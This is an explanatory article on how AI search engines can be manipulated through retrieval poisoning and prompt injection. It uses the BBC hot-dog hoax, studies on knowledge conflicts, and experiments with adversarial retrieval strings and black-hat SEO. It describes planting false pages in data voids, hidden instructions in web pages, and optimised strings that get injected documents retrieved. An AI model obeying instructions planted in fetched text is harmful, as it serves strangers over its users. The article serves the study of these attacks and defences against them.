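# Prompt injection and retrieval poisoning in AI search engines, and why some subjects are easier to manipulate than others

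## How an AI search engine turns web pages into an answer

An AI search engine searches the web, reads some of the pages it finds and writes an answer with links to its sources. ChatGPT does this when it searches, Perplexity does it for nearly every question, and Google does it in AI Overviews, the summaries above its ordinary results. The underlying technique is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a language model answers from documents that software fetches for the question, as well as from what the model learned in training. Almost anyone can publish a web page, so almost anyone can try to change these systems' answers. One method is prompt injection, in which a page contains text that the model treats as an instruction. Another is retrieval poisoning, which uses false evidence on a page to lead the model to the conclusion the author wanted.

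In February 2026 Thomas Germain, a technology reporter at the BBC, tried retrieval poisoning with himself as the subject. He spent about 20 minutes writing an article for his personal website that ranked technology journalists by their skill at eating hot dogs, with himself in first place. The article credited him with eating 7.5 hot dogs at a South Dakota championship that does not exist, according to Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything*. Within 24 hours ChatGPT, Google's Gemini chatbot and AI Overviews were repeating the ranking. In the Scientific American interview *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, Germain described a second invented ranking, of traffic police by their hula-hooping. The interviewer asked Google about it during the recording, and Google returned the made-up officers with their names and cities.

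Anthropic's Claude did not repeat the hot-dog claim. Landymore, in *It’s Comically Easy to Trick ChatGPT Into Saying Things About People*, counts this as a success for Claude, while Gizmodo leaves open whether Claude was more discerning or just slower to pick up the article. If Claude never fetched the page, it did not resist the manipulation. The other chatbots sometimes noted that the claim might be a joke. After Germain edited the article to say it was not satire, they seem to have stopped doing so.

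Google and OpenAI told Germain that they knew of the problem and were working on it. Google added that AI Overviews were "99% spam-free", according to BGR's *You Can Easily Trick AI Chatbots Like ChatGPT And Gemini*, which cites the BBC. Even if that figure is right, it is an average, so it offers little assurance about questions that hardly anyone has asked before. In May 2026 Google also expanded the opening definition in its spam policy, which had covered tricks that make content rank highly, to include attempts to manipulate AI responses. Search Engine Land prints the old and new wording side by side. PPC Land's *Google spam policies now officially cover AI Overviews and AI Mode* (2026) dates the change to 15 May and notes that it introduces no new rules. Ticong (2026), in *Google’s AI Search Can Be Tricked by Fake Web Pages*, an article on the BBC's later coverage, also reports Google's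 position that it was clarifying rules it already enforced.

When Gizmodo repeated the hot-dog question after the BBC story, Google's overview no longer named any journalist. Google may have fixed the problem, but several articles explaining the hoax were also online by then, and those alone could have changed the answer. Katie Notopoulos of Business Insider copied the trick by publishing a rival ranking with herself at the top, but the chatbot she targeted kept naming Germain. Germain guesses that his BBC article helped him, because it repeated the claim even while calling it untrue.

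Germain's stunt was a single case without controls, so it cannot show how often such stunts work. Liu, Hong and colleagues (2026) came closer to an experiment in *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*. They invented a concept with no earlier presence on the web and published posts about it. Eight of ten AI search engines cited the posts within seven days, so Germain's result was not a fluke.

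### From the question to the pages

Operators disclose only parts of their systems, and Liu and colleagues had to examine the systems in their study from the outside. The usual sequence of steps is still clear enough. The table lists whose text each step handles and which checks the operators or researchers describe, though a given system may run other checks.

| Step | Whose text | What the system checks |
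|---|---|---|
| Decision to search | The user's | Whether current information would help |
| Query rewriting | The model's, based on the user's | Fit with the question |
| Retrieval | Page authors' | Presence in the index, ranking, spam rules |
| Reranking | Page authors' | Relevance and signs of credibility |
| Text extraction | Page authors' | Whether the software can read the page |
| Assembly of the context | Operator's, user's and page authors' together | Length, sometimes relevance |
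| Writing | The model's | Whatever training and the operator's instructions encourage |
| Citation | The model's, with links to page authors' | Often little; the reader has to compare |

The first step is deciding whether to search the web. According to OpenAI's *Searching the web with ChatGPT*, ChatGPT may search automatically when a question would benefit from current information, and users can also ask for a search. Liu and colleagues put a panel of questions to ten systems (120 each, judging by their citation totals) and list a "trigger" rate for each system, apparently the share of questions that set off a search. It ranged from 80.8 per cent for Google's AI answers to 100 per cent for Grok and Perplexity. When no search takes place, the model answers from what it learned in training, so a page published yesterday cannot affect the answer.

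If the system does search, it seldom uses the user's own words. OpenAI gives the example of a researcher who asks about the latest drugs that target CCR8, a protein of interest in cancer treatment. ChatGPT might first search for "CCR8 immunotherapy drug development 2025" and then, after reviewing the results, for "CHS-114 conference 2025". The user never mentioned CHS-114, so the name presumably came from the first results, in which case text written by strangers had already influenced the search. The user's location and saved memories can also affect the queries. In its guide for website owners, Google describes a similar process called "query fan-out", in which a question about a lawn full of weeds becomes several simultaneous searches, including one for the best herbicides and one for removing weeds without chemicals. Anyone who tries to trace an answer by typing the original question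 into an ordinary search engine may therefore be looking at the wrong pages.

Outsiders' text enters during retrieval, when the search software draws candidate pages from an index, a stored copy of the parts of the web it has visited. The software can match words or embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. Texts about similar things have similar embeddings even when they share no words. The index may belong to another company. OpenAI's *ChatGPT search for Enterprise and Edu* describes how ChatGPT can send queries to Microsoft's Bing, so OpenAI relies partly on Microsoft's choices about which pages to include and which to discard.

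A page can appear in Google's AI answers only if Google has indexed it and can show it with a snippet, the short extract under a link in search results. Google's AI features also depend on the same ranking and spam-blocking systems as ordinary search. Google's spam policies forbid, among other things, text that human visitors cannot easily see, and the company enforces them with automated systems and, when needed, human reviewers. These checks can remove a lot of spam, but an automated filter may find very little to flag in a neatly written article on a personal website, with no hidden text or purchased links, even if every sentence in it is false.

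Publishing a page is not enough to get it into an AI search engine's answer. Liu and colleagues also published on a self-hosted WordPress site, and the systems had not cited it after a week, even when it held 40 posts. Germain's personal site appeared in answers within a day. The two tests differed in subject and timing, so it is hard to say why the results differed. One possible reason is the site's reputation. Google generally presumes that a new page matches the quality of the other pages on its domain, and a working reporter's website may have had a better record.

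A reranker, a second and more careful scoring program, then sorts the candidates and keeps the best. Liu and colleagues describe it as scoring pages for relevance and credibility. Neither is the same as truth. Germain's article was about as relevant as a page can be to a question about journalists and hot dogs, and it had next to no competition, because nobody else had written on the subject. (Such gaps, known as data voids, get a section of their own below.)

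### From the pages to the answer

Software next strips each surviving page down to its text. A human visitor to Germain's site would have seen that it was a reporter's personal homepage and taken that into account. How much of this context reaches the model depends on the system. The model may receive the address and title with the text, or a snippet, or selected passages. Because the software reads the page's code, it also extracts text that people cannot see, such as white letters on a white background, unless the operator has it removed.

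The system then combines the operator's instructions, the user's question and the fetched pages into the context, which is all the text the model reads before it answers. The model receives the context as one sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Systems select what to include because only a limited number of tokens fit and long contexts cost money. Anthropic's *Web search tool*, a page of documentation for developers, describes versions in which Claude can write and run code that filters the search results before they enter the context. Such a filter might well discard an irrelevant page, but there is no obvious reason it would discard a relevant page that is false.

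The model writes its answer from this mixture, which contains text from three parties with very different standing: the operator who runs the service, the user, and a stranger who published a web page. The model gives the stranger's text a lot of weight, for reasons covered in the next section.

Citation is the last step. A link shows that the system associates a page with a statement, but it does not guarantee that the page supports the statement or is correct. OpenAI warns that search results and citations can be incomplete, outdated or incorrect, and Germain told Scientific American that the information in an answer is sometimes nowhere on the linked page. Liu and colleagues report from earlier research that systems also visit pages they never cite, and use the cited ones unevenly. The researchers therefore put markers (invented names, phrases or numbers) in their posts and looked for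 these in the answers as well as counting links. Without markers, an investigator can miss a planted page that shaped the wording of an answer but got no link.

The number of citations varies widely between systems. In Liu and colleagues' panel, Grok averaged 52 per question and Qwen, Alibaba's chatbot, averaged about 6.5. Few people will check 52 links. A deep-research agent repeats the cycle of searching and reading many times for one question before it writes a long report. Its sources are even harder for the reader to check, because each round can bring in new pages and prompt new queries.

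### An injected instruction and a planted falsehood

Germain's article made a false claim but contained no instruction to the models. The search step fetched the article, and the models repeated the claim. They did what their operators had built them to do, which is to find a page that answers the question and report its contents. The models can be said to have "believed" the page only in the sense that their answers presented its claim as fact.

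Prompt injection is a different failure, in which the model follows instructions from someone with no right to give them. For example, a page that reviews vacuum cleaners might also contain an instruction for the language model to recommend a certain brand whatever the other sources say. If the model complies, it has treated a stranger's text as though the operator or the user had written it. This can happen even if all the reviews on the page are accurate.

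The two failures call for different defences. A filter that searches fetched pages for instructions might catch the passage in the vacuum-cleaner review, but it would find nothing in Germain's article. A rule that the model must confirm a claim in a second, independent source would have stopped the hot-dog ranking, at least until other people wrote about it. That rule does little good if the model is already following instructions in the page, since these can include an instruction to ignore the rule. The subject of the question also matters more for false evidence, which has to compete with other information about the subject from the model's training or the other search results. An injected instruction could in principle work on any subject, as long as the search step fetches the page.

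Germain's edit is a borderline case. His denial that the article was satire was a claim rather than an order, but it changed how the models treated the rest of the page. A planted page can also combine the two methods, so an assessor who sees a manipulated answer should not assume that only one was used.

Research papers make much the same distinction under slightly different names. Liu and colleagues distinguish indirect prompt injection, in which outside text in the context overrides the intended behaviour, from corpus poisoning, in which an attacker adds adversarial documents to the collection that the system searches. Much of the work on corpus poisoning assumes that the attacker can write to that collection directly. An attacker doesn't need such access to target a public AI search engine, because the collection is the web.

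Both failures differ from training-data poisoning, in which an attacker plants text in a model's training data to change what it learns. Press accounts of the BBC test sometimes confuse the two. Gizmodo explained the result by saying that companies scrape the web indiscriminately and feed what they find into the model without vetting. Retrieval is a far better explanation, because an article that surfaces in answers within a day has almost certainly arrived through live search. Landymore, following Germain, also describes the trick as aimed at questions whose answers the training data lack. An operator can undo retrieval poisoning by dropping a page from the index, but a falsehood that the model has learned survives the deletion of its source. If a false claim disappears when a user asks the same question with web search switched off, it probably came from a fetched page. Google notes that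 its generative models also learn patterns from publicly accessible pages, so a page planted for search today could end up in the training data of a later model.

### What a list of links would have shown

Search engines had a spam problem long before they wrote answers, but when they returned a list of links, the reader did part of the filtering. Someone who searched for the best hot-dog eaters in technology journalism would have seen a personal website whose owner had ranked himself first, probably among pages unrelated to the question. Those results are a warning because they show that hardly anyone has written about the subject except the man who named himself the winner. Germain told Scientific American that a reader who lands on his page can at least suspect him of bias.

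An AI search engine turns the same odd mixture into a paragraph, and its tone is the same whether it draws on fifty independent sources or one reporter's blog. Ticong reports that Lily Ray, the search consultant whose tip led Germain to the story, told the BBC that Google used to give people ten blue links to research for themselves and now gives them one answer. Landymore, citing Germain's article, writes that people are 58 per cent less likely to click on a link when an AI Overview appears above it.

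The model can include the warning in its written answer. When Gizmodo questioned it again, ChatGPT first listed famous technology reporters as hypothetical champions, saying that no data existed. When pressed for real information, it named Germain, linked to his article and dismissed the claim as resting mainly on "a single misleading or humorous source". Readers would have needed that warning on the first day, before anyone had explained that the article was a joke.

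## Why a model trusts the text it fetches

A language model gives a stranger's web page so much weight for four main reasons. The page reaches the model in the same stream of text as the operator's instructions. Training encourages the model to answer from the documents it receives. On many questions, the model has learned little that could contradict the page. And a page's text is a much clearer sign of its relevance than of its credibility. The shared stream matters most for prompt injection, while the other reasons mainly explain why planted falsehoods work.

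### Instructions and pages in one stream

When an AI search engine assembles the context, it usually labels the operator's text "system", the question "user" and the fetched pages "tool". Each label is just a few more tokens in the sequence. The model learns from many training examples to obey "system" text and only take information from "tool" text. No separate software enforces this difference while the model writes, whereas file permissions on a computer stop one user from changing another's files whatever that user types.

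Security engineers often compare prompt injection with SQL injection, a nearly 30-year-old attack on websites. SQL is the language programs use to send commands to databases. If a website pastes a visitor's input straight into a command, the visitor can type something that the database will run as part of it. Both attacks get a system to treat data as an instruction. But David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, calls the comparison dangerous in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025), because SQL injection has a reliable fix and prompt injection does not.

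The fix is the parameterised query. The program sends the database a command with a gap in it and supplies the visitor's input separately, so the database never treats that input as a command. This works because a database handles commands and data differently. A language model uses every token in the same way, to predict the next one. An operator therefore can't let a stranger's text inform the answer without the risk that it also changes the model's behaviour in other ways.

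David C gives the example of a recruiter who asks a model whether each CV meets the requirements for a job. A candidate can hide a request for approval in the CV, and the model may act on it. David C calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy". In computer security, a confused deputy is a program that an outsider tricks into using its special privileges on the outsider's behalf. Developers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but he expects that they can only reduce the risk of prompt injection. Marking pages as data, or training the model to ignore commands in them, still leaves instructions and data in one stream of text. His judgement is about current models, and a different design might one day keep the two apart.

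The labels have some effect, but models don't rely on them alone. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, measured how models internally represent the source of a passage and found that the passage's style affected that representation more than its label did. Developers also train models to rank instructions by source, which makes many injected instructions fail. However, the ranking helps only if the model identifies the source correctly.

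The shared stream may also matter for false evidence. A human reader could have treated Germain's denial that his article was satire as just his own claim about himself. To a model, it was more text that affected its predictions, which could be partly why the denial apparently ended the chatbots' warnings.

### Training to follow the documents

A model learns nothing new from the web after training, so an answer about this morning's election result has to come from a fetched page. Developers therefore have a good reason to reward answers that stay close to the documents in the context. The evidence that they do so, and that this makes models trust fetched text, is indirect because it comes from the systems' design and behavior rather than from any company's training records. *Don't Pick a Winner* (Pham Van and Tran, 2026) describes RAG as resting on the assumption that retrieved text is more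 reliable than the model's own knowledge.

A model has to trust at least some of the pages it fetches to report today's news. *ClashEval* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024) tested six models with and without a document that contained the answer. GPT-4o, then OpenAI's flagship, correctly answered 8.8 per cent of questions about recent Associated Press stories from memory, and 97.1 per cent when given the right article.

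Operators can partly control how much a model trusts retrieved text through their instructions. In their standard prompt, Wu and colleagues told the model to answer the question using the retrieved text, wording they based on popular open-source software for building RAG systems. They also tried a strict version, telling the model to use nothing else, and a loose one, inviting it to use reasonable judgement. GPT-4 followed the retrieved text less often with the loose version, and its choice depended more on how confident it was in its own answer.

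Pham Van and Tran measured how relying more heavily on its documents affects a system's answers. Their benchmark, GRACE, repeats each question with different versions of a small set of linked facts, so that only the context changes. One of the methods they tested was AdaCAD, a research technique that increases the context's influence on the answer, most strongly where the context changes the model's predictions most. They scored each method by the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, and allowed systems to decline to answer. With correct facts, Llama-3.1-8B, a small open-weight model, scored 66.8 with AdaCAD and 55.7 without it.

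The researchers then tested cases where the facts in the context were wrong but the model could answer correctly from memory. Without AdaCAD, the model answered wrongly in 19.9 per cent of these cases and declined to answer in most of the others. With AdaCAD, it answered wrongly in 69.7 per cent. Amplifying the context made the model better at reporting good documents but much worse at resisting bad ones. Commercial search engines may not use anything like AdaCAD, but any training that rewards agreement with the context, whether or not the context is right, risks the same trade-off.

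### When a page contradicts what the model knows

In May 2024 Google's AI answers advised people to add glue to pizza sauce and to eat a rock a day. According to Pham Van and Tran, the advice came from a joke in a forum thread and a satirical article. The model's training data had presumably made clear that rocks are not food. Researchers call a disagreement between the text in a model's context and what it learned in training a knowledge conflict.

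Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, gives a simple picture of how such a conflict ought to come out. In its odds form it reads:

odds after reading the page = odds before reading the page × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of finding such a page if the claim is true, divided by the probability of finding it if the claim is false. Suppose the ratio is 10. If a reader put the odds at 1000 to 1 against the claim before finding the page, the odds are now 100 to 1 against, a probability of about 1 per cent. If the reader had no view and started at even odds, the odds are now 10 to 1 in favour, a probability of about 91 per cent.

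| Odds before the page | Odds after the page | Probability after the page |
|---|---|---|
| 1000 to 1 against | 100 to 1 against | about 1% |
| 100 to 1 against | 10 to 1 against | about 9% |
| 10 to 1 against | Even | 50% |
| Even (no view) | 10 to 1 in favour | about 91% |

The page is the same in every row, and only the reader's prior knowledge differs. That difference is the simplest explanation of why an answer about an invented product is easier to change than one about a well-documented subject. Even odds are generous for an arbitrary claim, since a careful reader would start with some doubt that any particular journalist was a hot-dog champion. But nothing in the models' training favoured a rival, and Germain's page had little doubt to overcome.

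A ratio of 10 might be fair for an ordinary page, because most people who publish facts have some reason to think them true. But an attacker would publish a planted page whether its claim was true or false, so the correct ratio for that page is about 1, and a reader who knew its origin would not change their mind. The model cannot easily detect that the page was planted, so it gives the page the same weight as an ordinary one. Several agreeing pages can multiply the error, because their ratios should be multiplied together only if the pages are independent.

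Bayes' rule describes how an ideal reader updates beliefs, not what a neural network computes. *From Evidence to Belief* (2025) compared the two and found that a language model's confidence did not properly reflect how unreliable the evidence was. Irrelevant evidence has a likelihood ratio of 1 and should leave confidence unchanged, yet it lowered the model's confidence by most of the study's measures. The rule is still useful for predicting which claims are easier to change, but it is a poor guide to how often a given model will change its answer.

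*ClashEval* was an early test of the prediction. Wu and colleagues paired each of 1,294 questions with a document that contained the answer. The questions covered six subjects, including drug dosages, Olympic records and place names. They then changed the answer in the document, sometimes slightly and sometimes absurdly, and checked whether the model repeated the altered answer. When its own answer was right and the document's was wrong, GPT-4o followed the document 60.8 per cent of the time. Claude Opus, then Anthropic's largest model, did so 31.3 per cent of the time.

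In all six subjects, the more confident a model was in its own answer, the less often it followed the document. The researchers could measure confidence for three of the models, using the probability that a model assigned to the words of its answer before it saw the document. For each rise of 10 percentage points in this probability, the rate at which the model preferred the document fell by 4.5 points where the effect was strongest and by about 1 point where it was weakest. Both falls are much gentler than the drop from 91 per cent to 1 per cent in the worked example, although token probabilities are only a rough measure of belief.

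The size of the falsehood mattered too. When the researchers changed one document's maximum daily dose of olanzapine, an antipsychotic, for agitation from the correct 30 mg to 45 mg, GPT-4o repeated the false figure, but it did not do so when they changed the dose to 300 mg. This also fits the formula, because the model's prior knowledge weighs heavily against an absurd claim. A planted page that stays close to the truth is therefore harder for the model to reject, and probably harder for a reader to spot.

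*ClashEval* tested models that are now more than two years old, but newer work has found the same pattern. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) used a subject's popularity as a proxy for how firmly a model had learned a fact. The odds that a model would follow a context contradicting that fact fell by 31 to 40 per cent for each unit of popularity on a logarithmic scale. All five models showed the effect, which applies when a model is also drawing on its own knowledge, for example because it has already committed to an answer. The effect was strongest in Llama, which followed the false context in 84.6 per cent of cases when its knowledge was weakest and still did so in 53.8 per cent when its knowledge was strongest.

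Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026), in *Choosing a Side is not Enough*, found something similar in five recent models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5. They selected 86 exam questions in psychology, economics and health that every model answered correctly at least 80 per cent of the time. A language model then wrote a plausible document supporting a wrong answer to each question. When given this document and asked to choose an answer, the five models mostly chose the one it supported. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 chose the correct answer more often than the others. The models resisted false claims best on FaithEval, an older benchmark where those claims are more blatant.

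Only about a third of the responses mentioned that the document conflicted with the model's prior knowledge. Models were misled most often on psychology, where they also gave the fewest warnings. Gemini and the two open-weight models noted the conflict more often in their reasoning, which chat services often hide, than in their answers, so users could miss the kind of warning that Germain's readers needed. Claude noted conflicts more often in its answers.

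These rates do not apply directly to an AI search engine. The models in this test saw one document and had to pick one option, whereas a search usually returns several pages and the model can hedge. When Wu and colleagues added four related documents to the false one, GPT-4o wrongly followed it in 38.3 per cent of cases, down from 58.2 per cent. The wording of the task also matters. Luo and colleagues asked the models to use the false documents in realistic jobs, such as writing an official leaflet. Claude Sonnet 5 refused high-stakes jobs more often than the other models, while GPT-5.4 tended to do the work and correct the claim.

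The models seem to keep their knowledge while they read but fail to use it. On GRACE questions that the models could answer alone, Pham Van and Tran found that a wrong context cut the share of right answers to 8.2 per cent for Qwen3.5, a recent open-weight model, and 12.0 per cent for Llama. They then had each model write notes, from its own knowledge, about the facts in the context before it answered. With the notes, the share rose to 67.0 per cent for Qwen and 32.2 per cent for Llama.

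### Relevance is easier to judge than credibility

A model can judge a page's relevance by comparing its text with the question. The page's credibility depends mostly on things outside it, such as the author's record and motives, and whether anyone else has confirmed the claim. An attacker can write a false page that is perfectly relevant to a chosen question.

In *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024) measured what swayed the models of the time. They collected contentious questions, such as whether the sweetener aspartame is linked to cancer, and real web paragraphs that argued for each answer. They gave a model one paragraph for "yes" and one for "no" and recorded which answer it chose. A paragraph's win rate was the share of these pairings in which the model chose the answer that paragraph supported. For every model except GPT-4, paragraphs whose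 embeddings were closer to the question's had clearly higher win rates.

The researchers also edited the paragraphs and compared the effect with that of adding a harmless closing line. Edits that tied a paragraph more closely to the question raised its win rate substantially. Scientific references, extra information and a more objective tone, which a person might find reassuring, tended to make no difference or to lower it. These results don't establish that models ignore credibility. The models could hardly weigh a site's reputation, because Wan and colleagues did not show them the web address or publication date of any paragraph and told them to use only the text.

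Models can take a source's credibility into account when a label makes it plain. *Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) tested 13 open-weight models on pairs of contradictory facts, each attributed to an invented source. The facts were about fictional people, buildings and organisations, so no model could have learned the answer in training. Eleven of the models preferred facts from government agencies and newspapers to facts from private individuals and social media users. All 13 preferred a fact with a named source to one without. The models also favoured newspapers with larger circulations and social media accounts with more followers.

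This is only limited reassurance, because the researchers could reverse the preferences by repeating the claim from the weaker source. The labels in the test were also simple and true, whereas authors on the open web write their own pages, including any statement about who they are. The search software may pass on only part of the information that would help the model check. Most of the models also rarely declined to answer, even when they had that option and the evidence could not settle the question.

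The most detailed evidence on a commercial product comes from Guerra, Jobe and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs*. They asked ChatGPT 282 questions from BrowseComp, a benchmark whose obscure questions are hard to answer without searching, and recorded which pages it retrieved and cited. They labelled each page for 15 features and used logistic regression, a statistical model that estimates how each feature is associated with an outcome, holding the other features constant. They compared 894 retrieved pages with 4,153 relevant pages that ChatGPT had not retrieved, and separately compared 229 cited pages with 9,358 that it had retrieved but not cited.

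The results are odds ratios. An odds ratio of 2.26 for retrieval means that the odds of retrieval are 2.26 times as high for pages with the feature. If a page without the feature has a 20 per cent chance of being retrieved, a similar page with it has a chance of about 36 per cent. The table lists some features a human reader might use to judge a page.

| Feature of the page | Odds ratio for retrieval | Odds ratio for citation |
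|---|---|---|
| Accurate technical terms | 2.26 | 1.71 |
| Statistics | 2.11 | 1.17 |
| Inline citations | 1.34 | 1.22 |
| Clear provenance (author, date, contact details) | 0.88 | 0.91 (not significant) |
| Quotation from a named expert | 0.87 | 0.89 (not significant) |
| Authoritative tone | 0.91 (not significant) | 0.75 |
| Fluent prose | 0.67 | 0.58 |

Pages with technical terms, statistics and inline citations tend to be retrieved and cited more often, while a confident tone and polished prose do not help. Evidence is a better reason to use a page than style, but these features show only that a page contains numbers and references, and someone who invents a claim can invent those too, as Germain did with his hot-dog count. Pages with clear provenance are retrieved slightly less often, even though provenance might help a reader notice that an author is praising himself.

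The regression shows only an association, and only in ChatGPT. BrowseComp questions often ask for details such as the number of yellow cards in a football match, so pages full of statistics may do well because they contain the answers. If many of the useful pages are tables and lists, that could also explain the odd result for fluent prose. ChatGPT also did the labelling, though the researchers checked its reliability. The retrieval column reflects the search software as well as the language model. In a later experiment with their own pages, Guerra and colleagues found no detectable difference between pages with the five most promising features and pages with none (p = 0.455). Only 10 of the 56 pages had none, so the experiment could have missed a small effect. The odds ratios are therefore not a sound basis for predicting which planted pages will succeed.

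### What distrust would cost

Trusting fetched text improves a model's answers to most questions, so it isn't simply a defect for developers to remove. In *ClashEval*, giving GPT-4o the correct document raised its accuracy from 46.7 to 94.1 per cent across all questions, and from 57.8 to 86.3 per cent on drug dosages, where a careless answer could hurt someone. A newer model probably knows more of these answers already and would gain less, except on news. Wu and colleagues also supplied the right page in these tests, whereas a real search sometimes finds the wrong one.

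GPT-4o was also somewhat selective, following the document in 90.3 per cent of cases when only the document was right, compared with 60.8 per cent when only its own answer was right. Wu and colleagues tried to widen that gap. They compared the model's confidence with and without the document, each relative to its usual confidence in that situation, and kept the answer with the higher relative confidence. The rate of errors from following a wrong document fell from 30.4 to 10.7 per cent, but the rate from ignoring a right one rose from 2.1 to 8.5 per cent. The method helps overall in a test with a deliberately large share of false documents, but it could easily do more harm than good where nearly every document is right.

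Pham Van and Tran make the dependence exact. Let π be the share of contexts that are right. A system that always handles conflicts in the same way has an expected score of

π × (its score on right contexts) + (1 − π) × (its score on wrong contexts)

On GRACE with Qwen, the methods that followed the context scored between 64 and 72 when the context was right and between −57 and −74 when its answer was wrong. A method that scored 70 and −70 would have an expected score of 63 if 95 per cent of contexts were right. Qwen's own memory was right on 43.4 per cent of the questions and wrong on 44.6 per cent, a score of about −1, so following the context beats relying on memory once just under half of the contexts are right. A developer who looks at average accuracy will therefore train the model to trust the pages it fetches, and will usually be right to.

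An attacker who plants a page chooses which question to target, and for that question the share of correct pages may be close to zero even if the system looks excellent on average. The system also can't tell whether to trust the page by measuring how much it disagrees with the model's own answer. Pham Van and Tran prove that a measure that treats the two sources symmetrically can reveal a conflict but not which source is right. On GRACE, AdaCAD favoured a wrong context almost equally strongly whether the model's own answer was right or wrong.

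Their alternative estimates the reliability of the model's knowledge separately and lets the operator state how often the context is likely to be right (π). With the correct value of π, it matched or beat the best existing method at every mixture of right and wrong contexts they tested. The improvement disappeared on questions where the model lacked the relevant knowledge. These include questions about a product invented last week, because the model has no knowledge of it to compare with the page.

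## Checking which pages reach the model

However much a model trusts the text it fetches, a planted page cannot change an answer until the search step fetches it. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026), in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, write the attacker's chance of success as a product:

chance that an answer names the attacker's product = chance that the system fetches the altered page × chance that the answer names the product once the system has fetched the page

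In one of their tests, the planted page reached the model 60.6 per cent of the time, and the model named the product in 50.6 per cent of those cases, so about 31 per cent of all answers named it. *ClashEval* and similar experiments give the model a false document directly, so they measure only the second rate. An assessor can study the first without planting anything, by recording which pages a system uses and finding out who can write on them.

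### How the search step scores a page

Search software that uses embeddings usually compares a question with a page by cosine similarity. If q is the list of numbers that represents the question and p the list that represents the page, then

similarity = (q · p) / (|q| × |p|)

The top of the fraction multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds the results, and the bottom divides out the lists' lengths. The score runs from −1 to 1, and texts about the same thing score high. The software ranks all the documents in its collection by this score and passes a fixed number of the best to the model. If that number is five, a planted page must outscore the page currently ranked fifth. A middling score can be enough when nobody else has written on the subject.

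In *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier*, Chang, Bao and colleagues (2026) tested whether search systems retrieve injected instructions. They used 11 standard document collections, ranging from about 26,000 to 8.8 million documents, with 100 questions for each. For each question they added a single document that ordered the model to answer "Yes" whatever the user had asked. The document never ranked in the top five results. An order to say "Yes" has nothing to do with vaccines or share prices, so its embedding is far from that of a question about either. Many earlier experiments on prompt injection put the malicious text where the model was certain to read it, so their success rates leave out the hardest step, which is getting the text retrieved.

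The researchers then used an automated search to find a short string of words that moved the document's embedding closer to that of one chosen question. With that string at the front, the document reached the top five for nearly every question in most of the collections. The size of the collection made no visible difference, but the attack was more likely to fail when legitimate documents closely matched the question. In MS MARCO, a large set of web passages, the fifth-best legitimate document had a similarity to the question of about 0.82 where the attack failed and about 0.75 where it succeeded. In a medical collection where that figure averaged 0.64, the attack always worked. A subject with few good pages is thus easier to manipulate at the search step too, before the model's prior knowledge has any effect.

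Once the search step had retrieved the document, most of the 11 open models that Chang and colleagues tested followed the instructions in it. Among questions that a model had not answered with "Yes" before the attack, the success rate was often close to 100 per cent. The models were small by current standards, with at most 32 billion parameters. Models with extra instruction-following training were generally more vulnerable, and larger models were no safer than smaller ones.

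These rates are a poor guide to attacks on a public AI search engine. The attacker in the study could add a document directly to the collection, knew the user's question and could query the embedding model. A string built for one embedding model often failed on another, succeeding only 10 per cent of the time in one pairing. An AI search engine also rewrites the question, and it may rank pages by much more than similarity. The study does show that similarity scoring alone can't keep out a determined attacker.

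It is an even weaker barrier to false evidence, because a page like Germain's, written to answer a question, needs no special string to be retrieved. An instruction inside an otherwise genuine vacuum-cleaner review doesn't need one either, because the review is already relevant to searches about vacuum cleaners.

### What the search step does stop

Web search has other barriers, which work well against old-fashioned spam. For *Unveiling the Resilience of LLM-Enhanced Search Engines against Black-Hat SEO Manipulation*, Chen, Hong and colleagues (2026) collected 1,000 spam websites that had reached Google's top 50 results for some search term. The collection had 200 examples of each of five black-hat SEO techniques (search engine optimization that breaks the search engine's rules). One technique was link farms, which are networks of sites that link to one another to look popular. The researchers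 entered each search term three times in each of nine AI search systems and counted an attack as successful only if the final answer linked to the spam site.

| Stage | Attacks stopped, of those that reached it | Attacks left, of all those tried |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding whether to search | 15.7% | 84.3% |
| Retrieval | 98.2% | about 1.5% |
| Writing the answer | 85.2% | about 0.2% |

Together the stages stopped 99.78 per cent of attacks, most of them at retrieval. The two techniques that most often got through were cloaking, where a site shows the search engine's software a different page from the one visitors see, and "semantic confusion", where a spammer mixes illicit promotion with text copied from legitimate pages. Keyword stuffing, the repetition of popular search terms, never succeeded. Perplexity and Komo, a smaller AI search service, let the most attacks through. By the paper's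 stage-by-stage figures, roughly 2 per cent of the semantic-confusion attacks on Perplexity ended in a link. ChatGPT linked to none of the sites, but it never began a search for about three-quarters of the search terms. Many of the terms concerned illegal goods or services, so ChatGPT may search more often when asked ordinary questions.

Chen and colleagues counted an attack as stopped at retrieval whenever the spam site was missing from the results, so the 98.2 per cent figure doesn't measure how accurately the systems detect spam. Some of the systems use search services other than Google, where the site may never have ranked, and a site in 45th place on Google could be missing simply because a system reads fewer than 45 pages. The systems' models, such as GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5, are also well out of date, although the search software matters more for retrieval.

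Spammers can adapt too. The researchers built 450 websites to test seven strategies aimed at particular steps of AI search, and two of them doubled the rate of manipulation compared with an untailored site. Some bad sites also get through without visible tailoring. *Source Coverage and Citation Bias in LLM-based vs. Traditional Search Engines* (2025) found that 439 of the 125,555 domains in its search results, about 0.35 per cent, were labelled malicious, and that harmless-looking questions could bring them up.

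The spam study mostly concerned websites that a search engine can identify as untrustworthy and drop. Dropping Reddit, YouTube or Wikipedia would remove many useful pages, so a planted post there is much harder to exclude. An assessor therefore needs to know how much a system relies on such sites.

### Mapping the sites a system cites

The citation map by Liu and colleagues at Fudan University is a good example to follow. They put together their own set of questions because AI companies do not publish what their users ask. They used ChatGPT to suggest wordings and removed any that were ambiguous, repetitive or too local. The final set had 120 questions, 30 of each of four types, split about evenly between Chinese and English. Using equal numbers keeps any one type from dominating the result, though real users surely ask a different mix.

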